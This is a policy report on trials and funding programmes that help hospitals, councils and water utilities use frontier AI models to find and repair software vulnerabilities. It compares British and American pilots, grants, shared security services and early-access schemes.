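The mixed reports make sense if responders normally keep a small reserve, because a modest further rise in demand can then overwhelm firms that were only busy before. Suppose 20 teams serve a region and each case occupies a team for two weeks, so the teams can take ten new cases a week. In a normal week, eight victims call and all get help. If calls rise by 25%, to ten, everyone still gets help. If calls rise by 50%, the teams have to refuse two of twelve callers, and if calls double, they have to refuse six of sixteen.

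Harder cases also use up the reserve. Sophos had no more incidents than a year earlier but billed 23% more hours. If every case in the example took 23% longer, the 20 teams could start only about eight new cases a week, and the reserve would be gone without any increase in attacks. Staff fatigue would reduce capacity further. *The humans burning out on AI's cyber frontlines* (Sabin, 2026) describes responders who face many attacks, new vulnerabilities and false alarms all at once.

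Claims Journal attributes the surge in attacks to AI, and many of the security firms agree. Christiaan Beek of Rapid7 was more cautious, because the growth his firm saw was in minor intrusions and had been building all year. Britain's prime minister said an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions had used AI (Kobie (2026), in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity*). A shortage of responders affects a hospital the same way whether or not AI caused the extra attacks. The firms reporting the shortage gain customers when people worry about it, but they have little to gain from inventing clients they turned away.

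None of these reports has yet documented a hospital or police force going without help because responders had no capacity. It is reasonable to infer, though, that small public bodies would be among the first to lose out. Sygnia had no room for new business, which suggests that a victim with an existing contract stands a better chance. A town with no security budget is unlikely to have one, and it would be bidding against banks and technology companies.

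The New Mexico case is evidence on the other side. The hospital there was fully working again on 28 October, the day before Sygnia turned callers away, and the FBI was already involved. Governments may give priority to a state's only trauma centre. A rural clinic or a sheriff's office with an out-of-date jail roster would have a weaker claim on the same responders, and if several hospitals were down that week, it might have to wait until all of them had been helped.

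## Field trials: public bodies using AI to find and fix flaws

A hospital that fixes its flaws before attackers use them has less need for incident responders, who are scarce. In the laboratory, AI models find many flaws cheaply, but a public body also has to check the findings and make the repairs on top of its other work. In 2026, four trials used models to help public services find and fix flaws. Only the two British trials have published results, and both had security specialists available.

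### The British government's pilot

The larger British trial lasted a month. Teams from nine government organisations met in person every week and used frontier models to search for unknown flaws in source code the government had already published. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre, a partnership between the NCSC and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, ran the pilot under the Government Cyber Action Plan, with help from specialists at AISI and the NCSC. *When AI Leaves the Lab*, which the centre published in June 2026, describes the results.

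The teams identified 407 findings. The worst could have let outsiders get past a login, see data or run their own commands on a government system. Staff already knew about some of the weaknesses and had other protections in place, but the rest were new. The organisations fixed all the critical ones and saw no sign that anyone had exploited any of the 407. The centre does not say how many were critical, how many were new, or how many of the less serious ones the organisations fixed.

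The pilot was quick to start because it used public code. The organisations had checked the code before publishing it, so they could show it to AI companies with little further review. Public code was also a sensible place to begin because attackers can search it with similar models.

No comparison group searched the same code without AI. One team gave its model the results of conventional scanning tools, so its findings were partly due to those tools. But according to the centre, the models traced flaws that ran through several connected services, which conventional scanners cannot do.

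### What £32 per finding leaves out

The pilot used £13,000 worth of tokens, or about £32 per finding and £1,400 per organisation, which even a small council could afford. But the £13,000 does not include the wages of the people who attended the sessions, checked the findings and repaired the code.

Suppose staff cost £50 an hour, checking a finding takes two hours, and 100 of the 407 findings need a repair that takes eight hours. Checking would cost £40,700 and repairs £40,000. Adding the tokens would bring the total to £93,700, or £937 per repaired flaw. Tokens would make up only 14% of the total. The wages and times are invented, but tokens would remain a small part of the cost under most plausible assumptions.

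The centre calls triage (sorting findings by whether they are real and how urgent they are) "essential". Agents produced suspected flaws far faster than people could check them. Teams kept the work manageable by giving the models narrow tasks and filtering out weak findings, and on one team a person still checked every line. Poorly directed searches wasted tokens on unimportant code, and weak review left busy security staff to do the checking.

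The centre also warns that finding a flaw does not fix it, because each finding still had to go through the usual repair process. The 407 findings average 45 per organisation. If all of them needed repair, a team that can fix 20 flaws a month would spend more than two months on its 45 and fall behind on everything else.

How the teams used a model mattered more than which model they used. With well-designed tasks, many models scanned code about as well as the very best, but the best findings still relied heavily on human expertise. A council with two IT staff can therefore probably use a cheaper model, but it lacks the experts who would help it get the best findings.

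### The second phase

The centre planned a second phase with more departments, more models and code that the government keeps private. On 1 December, The i Paper's *The 1,300 security flaws lurking in Whitehall* (2026) reported that AI models had found 1,300 vulnerabilities across 18 departments. Chapman (2026), in *AI uncovers 1,300 flaws in UK government cyber defences*, calls the work Project Dromos and says it prompted new investment in security. Dromos is probably the second phase, since it covers twice as many organisations as the first.

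The new total averages 72 findings per department, up from 45 in the first pilot. If it includes the original 407, the later work added about 900. The teams had more practice and probably better models, and private code has had less outside scrutiny, so the increase doesn't mean that government software got worse. The number of findings is also a poor measure of safety until the departments have fixed the serious ones.

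Lojo (2026) reports in *Researcher Finds 100-Plus Flaws in UK Government Code* that a researcher found more than 100 serious flaws in British government code in November. The flaws may be in code from bodies outside the pilot or in code written since, or the pilot may have missed them. In any of these cases, departments would have to keep searching for flaws and paying for the searches.

### AISI's test on its own systems

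AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a smaller British trial, a two-week search for mistakes in the settings of the institute's research platform, which runs on rented cloud computers. The teams worked on a separate test copy, so they put no real data at risk. The tokens cost less than £1,000.

AISI first used a coding agent to review the platform's source code. This method was the easiest to start and produced the most warnings of "high" or "critical" flaws, but it took the most staff time overall. Many of the flaws were less serious than reported or impossible to exploit in practice, and some were deliberate compromises by the engineers. Only the most experienced engineers could sort the important warnings from the rest.

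AISI also let an agent explore the copy by itself, and had a security researcher direct a model and approve each of its actions. These methods took more preparation but gave more conclusive results. Both found a flaw that could have let an ordinary user reach other people's data and that a routine review would probably have missed. One model found it for under £150. AISI fixed this and several other real problems.

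A small council would probably choose the code review, because it is the easiest to set up. It would then have a long list of doubtful warnings and nobody senior enough to sort through them. AISI employs people who study AI hacking, so its two weeks are a poor guide to how long a hospital would need.

The copy of the platform used in the test had the same monitoring as the real one, but a basic commercial alert system flagged none of the agents' activity. A more advanced system recognised some of it as abnormal. This was only one platform, but the result suggests that a public body shouldn't rely on a basic alert product to catch an AI agent.

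### Pilots for American local governments and water utilities

Two American pilots are aimed at organisations with fewer staff. The Center for Internet Security (2026) announced the first, with OpenAI, on 3 September. Its participants are state, local, tribal and territorial governments and operators of critical infrastructure, chosen to vary in size, region and quality of security. They will use OpenAI's technology to find flaws, check them, decide which to fix first and support the repairs. The center promises to publish guidance and lessons for others. Its announcement does not give the number of participants, the budget or a target for success, such as a shorter time to repair.

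In *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), OpenAI commits $1 billion in subsidised access, which it wants defenders to use within six months, but does not say how much will go to this pilot. OpenAI sets the price of its own models, so the subsidy may cost it much less than $1 billion. The company acknowledges that access is useful only to defenders with training and support, so the pilot includes guided training and hands-on help for an initial group of public bodies and water systems.

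OpenAI had already offered up to $1 million in free credits, access and technical help to states and utilities affected by the attacks on water systems. It reports that teams used this support to review code and settings, develop patches and confirm fixes while the water systems kept running. This is encouraging, but OpenAI is describing help it supplied itself, and it does not say how many utilities took part or how many flaws they fixed.

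The other pilot, Project Watershed 250, began in Texas on 31 August and is due to last six months. Axios' *Trump administration launches new program to secure water systems* (2026) lists 13 companies, including Microsoft, Google and the industrial security firm Dragos, that are providing free services to water utilities. Texas Cyber Command, a state agency, is running the pilot with two federal agencies as partners. The White House hopes to extend it to other states and rural communities.

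According to Texas Cyber Command's *Texas to lead “Project Watershed 250” cybersecurity pilot*, utilities in the pilot will receive security assessments and hands-on help with repairs. CyberScoop reports that they will also get AI tools and that testers will try to breach their defences. If each of the 13 participating companies helped 20 different systems, the pilot would reach 260 of the more than 7,400 public water systems in Texas, or about 3.5%.

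As of early December, about halfway through the Texas pilot, neither American trial had published results.

| Trial | Participants | Funding | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|
| British government pilot | Nine government organisations, for one month | £13,000 in tokens, plus unpublished staff costs | 407 findings, all critical ones fixed |
| AISI cloud test | AISI's own teams, for two weeks | Under £1,000 in tokens, plus unpublished staff costs | Several real problems fixed |
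| Center for Internet Security and OpenAI | State and local bodies and water systems, number not published | Subsidised access from OpenAI, amount not published | None yet |
| Texas water pilot | Water utilities, number not published, for six months | Services free to utilities | None yet |

The Texas results, when they come, may be hard to interpret. Suppose the participating utilities fixed half of their reported flaws within a month before the pilot and 80% during it. If other utilities, alarmed by the July attacks, improved from 50% to 75% over the same period, the pilot would account for only about five of the 30 percentage points. Without figures for those other utilities, officials could credit the pilot with all 30. Even with them, officials would struggle to separate the effect of the AI tools from that of the human assessors and the free repairs. Some of the most useful repairs,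 such as disconnecting a pump's controller from the internet, don't require AI.

### Can a town with one IT worker use these tools?

Specialists who work with American state and local governments doubt that access to models will help the weakest public bodies. Many towns and schools still struggle with basics such as multi-factor login. Axios reports that even with the best models, they would probably not have the people or money to fix everything the models found. Chris Grove of the security firm Nozomi Networks said that adding AI to bad security produces far more problems to solve. Some state and local bodies are in no hurry to get access because they could not use it.

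Surveys of staffing support the objection. StateScoop's *Center for Internet Security launches AI cyber defense pilot* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which 80% of local government respondents had fewer than five dedicated security employees. 35% of local governments met a benchmark for good security practice, compared with 46% of state governments. Tyler Scarlotta of the Center for Internet Security said a city or county may have a single IT or security employee, who is already busy with daily tasks. That person is unlikely to have time to sort a model's warnings.

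The Center for Internet Security runs an AI pilot but does not recommend starting with AI. Its paper *Mythos AI* advises leaders to worry less about particular tools and more about whether they know what they need to protect and apply basic measures everywhere. The pilot could still help small public bodies if the training covers those basics.

State officials answer this objection by saying that a central team can use the tools on behalf of places that cannot. At a congressional hearing in May, Tennessee's chief information officer, Darby (2026), described local governments that rely on part-time workers to run systems that support emergency services. Her state pays outside firms to manage security for places with no IT staff. Colin Ahern, New York's director of security and intelligence, asked Congress to give state security centres access to the best defensive AI at the same time as federal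 agencies and large technology companies.

The case for a central team is strongest when many bodies use the same product. Suppose a model finds a possible flaw in a program that 200 councils run, and that checking it takes two hours and installing the fix takes one. The work takes 600 hours in total if every council does both jobs, but 202 if a central team does the check once for everyone. This removes nearly all the checking, which needs the most expertise, but each council still has to spend an hour installing the fix unless the team can do it remotely.

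New York already has such a team. Its state security centre employs 65 analysts and works around the clock, and the state provides monitoring software for about 103,000 local government computers and other devices. In 2024, the service detected and stopped an intrusion in one county within 37 minutes. Ahern said that a similar intrusion in a county without the service took two days to clean up. Ahern, who was asking for federal money, chose both incidents, and they involve monitoring rather than AI searches for flaws. They are some evidence that a central team can act quickly for a county, but weaker evidence that frontier models would make it quicker.

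NASCIO and Deloitte found growing interest among American states in centralised support for local governments. Britain's science and technology department already helps thousands of organisations with vulnerabilities by combining technology with hands-on advice, according to *How DSIT Protects Thousands of UK Orgs from Cyber Vulnerabilities* (Palmer, 2026). The British AI pilot also had central organisers and specialists, but the participating organisations supplied their own teams. Nothing reported so far from the four trials shows what happens when a central team runs the models for a body with no security staff.

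### Software that public bodies cannot repair

The participants in both British trials owned the code or settings they were testing, so they could repair the flaws they found. In Quinlan's article, however, Randy Rose says that most of the newly found flaws affecting state and local governments are in commercial and open-source products they depend on. The governments have to wait for the makers to patch those products.

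Darby expects that government security teams will more often have to protect systems themselves before the maker has a patch ready. Ireland's NCSC warned that organisations with old or unsupported software may have few ways to repair it. So a council in that position might learn of more flaws from AI without being able to fix more.

Customers have much more control over their settings. A council can close unused accounts, restrict who can open a shared folder and take an old server off the internet. AISI's test dealt largely with mistakes in settings like these, and its agents found problems that the institute could fix itself. Small public bodies may therefore gain more from AI that checks their settings than from AI that searches code, if someone who understands their systems reviews the changes first.

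## Programme records: funding, shared services and early access to models

A town with one IT worker could act on the flaws that AI finds if it had more money, more help, better tools or fewer patches to install. Governments and technology companies have programmes or proposals to provide each of these, but they count dollars, members and projects far more often than flaws fixed or attacks prevented. Two American programmes that local governments relied on lost their federal funding in autumn 2025, months before models could write reliable exploits.

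### Grants for states and towns

Congress created the State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program in 2021. It gives money to states, which must direct at least 80% of it to local government services. The programme had provided $1 billion by the time it lapsed on 30 September 2025, according to The Record's *Full renewal of state and local cyber grants program passes in House*. A stopgap law revived it, but only until 30 January 2026, according to the National Association of Counties' *Congress Considers Bills to Reauthorize State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program*.

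In November 2025 the House of Representatives passed the PILLAR Act, which would renew the programme until 2033. The bill does not name a sum (GovTech, *Congress Moves to Revive State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program*), so Congress would still have to decide how much to spend. The Senate sent the bill to a committee, where it remained on 1 September 2026. Quinlan reported that day that the states' technology chiefs were again asking for renewal (*Restoring State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program tops NASCIO’s congressional priorities*, 2026). Officials from Florida, New York and Tennessee were still asking that November (StateTech, *States to Congress*, 2026).

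The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bills it has not passed by then lapse, and sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Temporary funding for the whole federal government runs out on 11 December, according to NACo's *Senate Appropriations Committee releases all twelve appropriations bills* (2026).

In June a coalition of state and local associations asked the Senate for $300 million. SC Media's *State and local governments request $300 million for cybersecurity grants* (2026) describes this as annual funding, while Quinlan says the request covers one year. Either way, it is somewhat more than the programme's average of $250 million a year. Local services would get at least $240 million. If that were divided equally among the 18,574 public bodies that belonged to a national security-sharing centre in 2025, each would get about $12,900, which would not pay for one employee.

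The best evidence on what the money bought comes from GAO, Congress's audit office. StateScoop reports that by August 2024 the programme had provided $172 million for 839 projects in 33 states and territories, or about $205,000 each. About $22 million went to detecting attacks, $20 million to protecting systems and $75 million to projects with several purposes. Some projects introduced multi-factor login, according to Route Fifty's *States used cyber grants for ‘hundreds’ of key projects, report finds* (2025). But GAO set out to classify the projects, check how officials had approved them and collect opinions, so its review can't show whether the projects prevented any attacks.

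State officials liked the programme but told GAO they worried about keeping projects going after the grant ended. Recipients must also pay a share of the cost, and that share rises every year. For a $50,000 project, a town pays $5,000 at a 10% share and $20,000 at 40%. The PILLAR Act would stabilise these shares.

A town also has to know that the money exists and ask for it. In an earlier report on other federal grants, GAO warned that smaller governments are likely to lack anyone who can write an application, according to a summary in *These federal grants could help shore up your cyberdefences* (Murakami, 2023). Those that do apply may not get the money. In the programme's first year, Connecticut could meet only half of the requests it received, according to Governing. Under the PILLAR Act, CISA would make a particular effort to reach rural governments, and GAO would regularly review the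 programme, including how recipients use AI (*Cybersecurity grants for states and tribes move through Congress*, Western Water, 2025).

### Security teams that many bodies share

For more than 20 years, federal subsidies let the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), which the Center for Internet Security runs, offer free membership to American public bodies. MS-ISAC sends warnings about ransomware and other attacks, recommends defences and monitors some of its members' networks. In a letter published by Major County Sheriffs of America (2025), associations of state and local officials described using it every day to protect hospitals, police forces and courts.

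The Department of Homeland Security cancelled the funding in 2025, and the centre began charging fees. When the funding ended, it had 18,574 members, including every state. By June 2026 it had 5,618, a fall of 70%, Cybersecurity Dive reports. Washington State left because of a budget deficit, and its departure cut off nearly 500 local bodies. Kentucky reviewed its own programmes and left because it decided membership was not worth the price. Kentucky's reason is harder for the centre's supporters to answer, because they have no before-and-after figures to counter it.

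The Center for Internet Security's *Impact of Federal Funding Cuts to the Value of MS-ISAC CTI* argues that the change has had little effect on the quality of the centre's intelligence. That may be true, since the centre still collects data from about 400,000 devices, but it does little to help the nearly 13,000 organisations that are no longer members. They may also find it harder to get affordable insurance, because insurers take membership into account.

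Just over half of the remaining members, 2,895, belong because they are in one of the 15 states that pay for all their localities. Local governments in those states don't have to apply or pay the fee themselves. Elsewhere, small bodies depend on subsidies from the Center for Internet Security, which go to 254 of the 1,592 members with annual budgets below $25 million. The nonprofit spent about $1 million a month supporting the MS-ISAC in 2025 and would not tell Cybersecurity Dive how long it could continue.

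States that still have federal grants can't use them to fill the gap. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Washington limits states' access to critical cyber resources* objects that the government forbids recipients to spend the grants on MS-ISAC membership. In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner proposed a bill to restore the centre's federal funding (GovTech, *Senate Bill Would Restore Federal Funding for MS-ISAC*, 2026). The bill faces the same January deadline as the PILLAR Act.

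Britain has instead given central government a larger role. The UK government's *Government Cyber Action Plan* (2026) puts more than £210 million into a Government Cyber Unit, which will set standards, provide central services and direct the response to fast-moving attacks. The unit is due to have its main functions in place by April 2027, and a second phase of expansion runs to April 2029. The plan also drops an earlier target for every government organisation to be able to resist known flaws and methods of attack by 2030. Ministers now say that date is not achievable. The UK government attributes the plan to the Starmer government of 2024 to 2026, so its later phases depend on other ministers.

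Among these schemes, only the British service that scans public bodies for flaws has before-and-after figures for repair times. The median time to fix flaws outside the domain records fell by 21 days, which would offset most of the 29 days of exposure that faster exploits added in the earlier example. The UK government also reports that the backlog of critical domain flaws fell by 75%.

There is no comparison group, so some of the improvement might have happened anyway. The UK government's *Vulnerability Monitoring Service Authorisation Policy* limits the scans to internet-facing systems, so they miss internal ones, such as an old server in a hospital. The service sends instructions to hospitals and councils, but each has to make the repairs itself. Under the action plan, NHS trusts and councils remain responsible for their own security, and the new unit will usually deal with them through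 the department for their sector. The Record, reporting the same figures, added that threats have grown much faster than the government's defences.

The European Commission's January 2025 action plan for hospitals proposed a support centre at ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency, along with an early-warning service and vouchers that member states could offer to small hospitals. The vouchers depend on funding from national governments, so a hospital's chances of receiving one vary by country.

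In June 2024 Microsoft and Google began offering rural American hospitals free or discounted security products and advice. Some of Microsoft's free offers lasted a year, after which a hospital has to pay or do without. A hospital that builds its defences around one company's discounts will also find it hard to leave. The discounts help with a shortage of money, but someone at the hospital still has to set up the products.

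Several American states also have volunteer corps, such as the Ohio Cyber Reserve and the Michigan Cyber Civilian Corps, that they can send to a town after an attack. These corps are useful when commercial responders are turning clients away, as they were in October 2026. But many volunteers have security jobs, and their employers also need them most during a surge of attacks. Volunteers who come for a week after a break-in also cannot do a town's monthly patching.

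### Early access to capable models

Some AI companies have delayed the wide release of their most advanced models to give key partners time to patch vulnerabilities, as Hadas Gold reported for CNN. Anthropic did so in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, through Project Glasswing. The partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber lets users who verify their identity work with fewer restrictions, and the company later added the subsidies that support the Center for Internet Security's pilot.

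There is a good case for giving large software makers early access first. A town clerk has no use for a model that finds flaws in Windows, but benefits if Microsoft uses the model and the clerk's computer installs the fix overnight.

Whether early access protects public services in time depends on how quickly fixes are released and installed. Open-weight models trail the best models by roughly four to seven months, so a software maker might have a model 150 days before attackers can get an equal one. If the maker finds a flaw on day 30 and releases a fix on day 90, a council that installs it in 32 days is protected against the flaw on day 122, four weeks before attackers get an equal model. A hospital that has to wait 100 days for a device manufacturer's approval is protected on day 190, 40 days too late. Attackers who study the fix to find the flaw may not need the best model, so they could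 attack even the council before it installs the fix.

Large firms gain most directly from early access because AI developers choose them as partners. That choice is defensible for browsers and operating systems, but it can leave out the small companies that write booking systems for clinics or case-file software for police forces. Such a company may have a few dozen customers and no security researchers. As attacks become cheaper, attackers will reach its program if it is easy to exploit, and whether the company gets help before then depends on whether an AI developer has chosen it as a partner.

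### What Executive Order 14409 has delivered

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It gave the Department of Homeland Security, acting through CISA, 30 days to issue directives and guidance. Among other things, these were to make it easier for state and local authorities, rural hospitals and local utilities to get security tools and, "where appropriate", frontier models.

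The order provides no money for this. It applies "subject to the availability of appropriations" and creates no right enforceable in court. It directs the budget office to look for existing grants with funds to spare, but these would go to applicants developing AI tools to detect flaws, so a hospital that needs someone to install patches would not qualify. Dowdall and Moore, in *White House Signs Executive Order on Increased Cybersecurity Defense for AI*, tell county governments that the order puts no new duties on them and could give them access to federal services and AI tools.

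The order's most visible result is Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws. Companies and agencies report the flaws they find, and the clearinghouse is supposed to confirm and rank them, coordinate the patches and prevent participants from scanning the same code twice. The order set a deadline of 2 July, and the White House announced the launch on 14 July. White House (2026) says that Gold Eagle has begun to receive and rank flaws, using existing federal resources, but gives no figures for flaws received or fixed.

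Gold Eagle coordinates repairs but cannot order a company to make them. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reports that the administration had not said which agency would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* places it in the Treasury. Data protection matters because a ranked list of serious, unfixed flaws would be very useful to an attacker.

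*White House bets on AI clearinghouse to close gap* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that analysts doubted from the start whether the clearinghouse would get flaws fixed, rather than whether it could find more of them. Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) called the government's promises overblown but thought the project could help organisations decide what to patch first. A short, trustworthy list could help a small IT team achieve more in the same hours.

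Hospitals have received mostly advice. The US health department's preparedness office, ASPR, described its contribution to the order in October. ASPR (2026) recommends two industry guides on the risks of AI, a set of voluntary security goals and a toolkit for hospitals to measure themselves against those goals. The goals are sensible and cover multi-factor login, an inventory, timely patching and a plan for incidents. Most of this advice was already available to rural hospitals before the order. ASPR does not mention money or access to frontier models.

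CISA, the agency responsible for helping local bodies, has also become weaker. The administration has cut the agency's staff and reorganised its partnership programmes, and Cybersecurity Dive found many state and local officials unsure how far they could rely on it. CISA replied that it regularly gives them intelligence, expertise and free tools. In October it had no part in the government's latest AI security project, according to *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026). The order names Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, in most of its tasks, but in November he was leaving after clashes with other officials over AI security (Geller, 2026, *National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross leaving the government*).

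The order also sets up a voluntary framework for early access. Developers can let the federal government use a powerful new model for up to 30 days before they give it to other trusted partners, and can choose those partners together with the government. This could partly answer the complaint that a private company alone decides which infrastructure to defend first, but it is hard to check whether it has. The Information reported in November 2026 that officials would not disclose how the framework works (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). A hospital therefore cannot find out whether its suppliers are among the chosen partners.

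Representative Josh Gottheimer and four co-sponsors from both parties have proposed to pay for what the order leaves unfunded. Their AI Cyber Defense Act, introduced on 21 September, would set up a CISA programme that gives operators of critical infrastructure free use of AI models and technical help, with priority for nonprofit, publicly owned, rural and small organisations. The bill would authorise $100 million from 2027 to 2031, but Congress would have to provide the money separately (Starks, 2026, *After water attacks, Capitol Hill offers its own proposal*). Critics of the Texas water pilot had complained that it relied on companies' goodwill and had no significant budget.

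Over five years, $100 million comes to $20 million a year, enough to give 1,000 organisations $20,000 each annually. Gottheimer says many communities cannot afford the tokens. But in the British government's pilot, tokens were cheap and staff time was scarce. If the bill passes, its technical help will probably matter more to a small town than its free models. Like the other bills, it will lapse if Congress does not pass it by 3 January.

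### Fewer patches to install by hand

Automatic updates are the simplest way to reduce the work of patching, because the maker installs the fix and the customer only has to leave the feature on and let the machine restart. They suit office computers and websites better than equipment on hospital wards.

A bad update spreads as fast as a good one. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world. The British action plan puts the cost to the UK economy at £1.7 billion to £2.3 billion, although no attack was involved. Makers can reduce this risk by sending an update to a small share of machines first, which leaves the rest exposed for a day or two longer. That delay matters when exploits arrive within hours, but it is short compared with a patch gap of 32 or 43 days.

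Many serious software flaws come from mistakes in how a program reads and writes the computer's memory, and safer programming languages such as Rust prevent most of these automatically. Google reported in 2024 that memory mistakes had fallen from 76% of the flaws in its Android phone software to 24% in about five years, as its programmers wrote more new code in safer languages. This is among the best evidence for any measure, but Google has thousands of programmers and mainly changed how it wrote new code. Existing software, such as a records system that a hospital bought in 2012, won't benefit until somebody replaces it.

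Laws and contracts can make suppliers do more. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, whose main duties apply from December 2027, requires makers of connected products to fix flaws and supply security updates for a set period. It excludes medical devices, which have their own rules. Since 2023, companies seeking US approval for a new connected medical device have had to show how they will deal with flaws. Neither rule does much to protect the scanners and pumps that hospitals already own.

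Under Britain's action plan, the Government Cyber Unit will use the state's buying power by writing security requirements into formal partnerships with the government's largest suppliers and holding them to account, acting as a single customer. In Nather's terms, this gives small bodies influence they lack. The whole government might persuade a global software company to patch faster, which a council could never do alone. The approach covers "strategic" suppliers, so a firm that sells only to a few dozen police forces may fall outside it.

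Research on automated patching aims to address hospitals' reluctance to update devices that are in use. In 2024 ARPA-H, a US government health research agency, announced a programme called UPGRADE with more than $50 million in funding. It is meant to build digital copies of hospital equipment so that software can test fixes on the copies before anyone updates the real devices.

The August 2025 final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a related government competition, gives some idea of what such software could do. Competing systems found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in open-source programs and patched 61%, at an average cost of about $152 per task. Models have improved a lot since then. But the competing systems could read and change the code they were repairing, whereas a hospital can't do this with an infusion pump and would need the manufacturer's cooperation to use even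 a good automatic patch.

### What reaches a town with no security staff

In a town where the school nurse looks after the computers, a programme's budget matters less than the work it leaves for local staff to do. The table lists that work for the main measures.

| Measure | Money | Status in December 2026 | What the town still has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| US grant programme | $1 billion so far, $300 million requested | Lapsed, renewal stuck in the Senate | Apply, pay its share, find someone to do the work |
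| MS-ISAC | Membership fees and some subsidies | 5,618 members in June, down from 18,574 | Pay, unless its state does, and act on warnings |
| British central scanning | Cost not published separately | Running for 6,000 bodies | Make each repair |
| Gold Eagle | Existing federal resources | Running since July | Install the patches |
| AI Cyber Defense Act | $100 million over five years, not yet provided | Introduced in September | Apply, and act on what the models find |
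| Early access for software makers | Developers' credits | Running | Install the makers' fixes |
| Automatic updates | Usually included in the software's price | Common in office software | Leave them on and replace unsupported systems |

Automatic updates require the least work from a town, and they also let it benefit from software makers' early access to models. When Microsoft finds a flaw with an advanced model, an update fixes it on the computer of a nurse there without her knowing about it. Grants and free models require the most work, because she would have to write an application and then manage a project or sort through a model's warnings. The bodies most likely to apply are those that already have someone with time to do it.

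However, updates cannot close an unused account, take a pump's controller off the internet or detect an intruder at night. The town needs outside staff for those tasks. The arrangements in Tennessee and New York go further than MS-ISAC's warnings or Britain's alerts because such staff do part of the work.

They also cost money every year. The grant programme could help pay for them, since most of its funds must go to local services and many states have used it to build security programmes that cover their towns. Its lapse therefore probably hurts towns with no security staff more than cities that could use a free model on their own.
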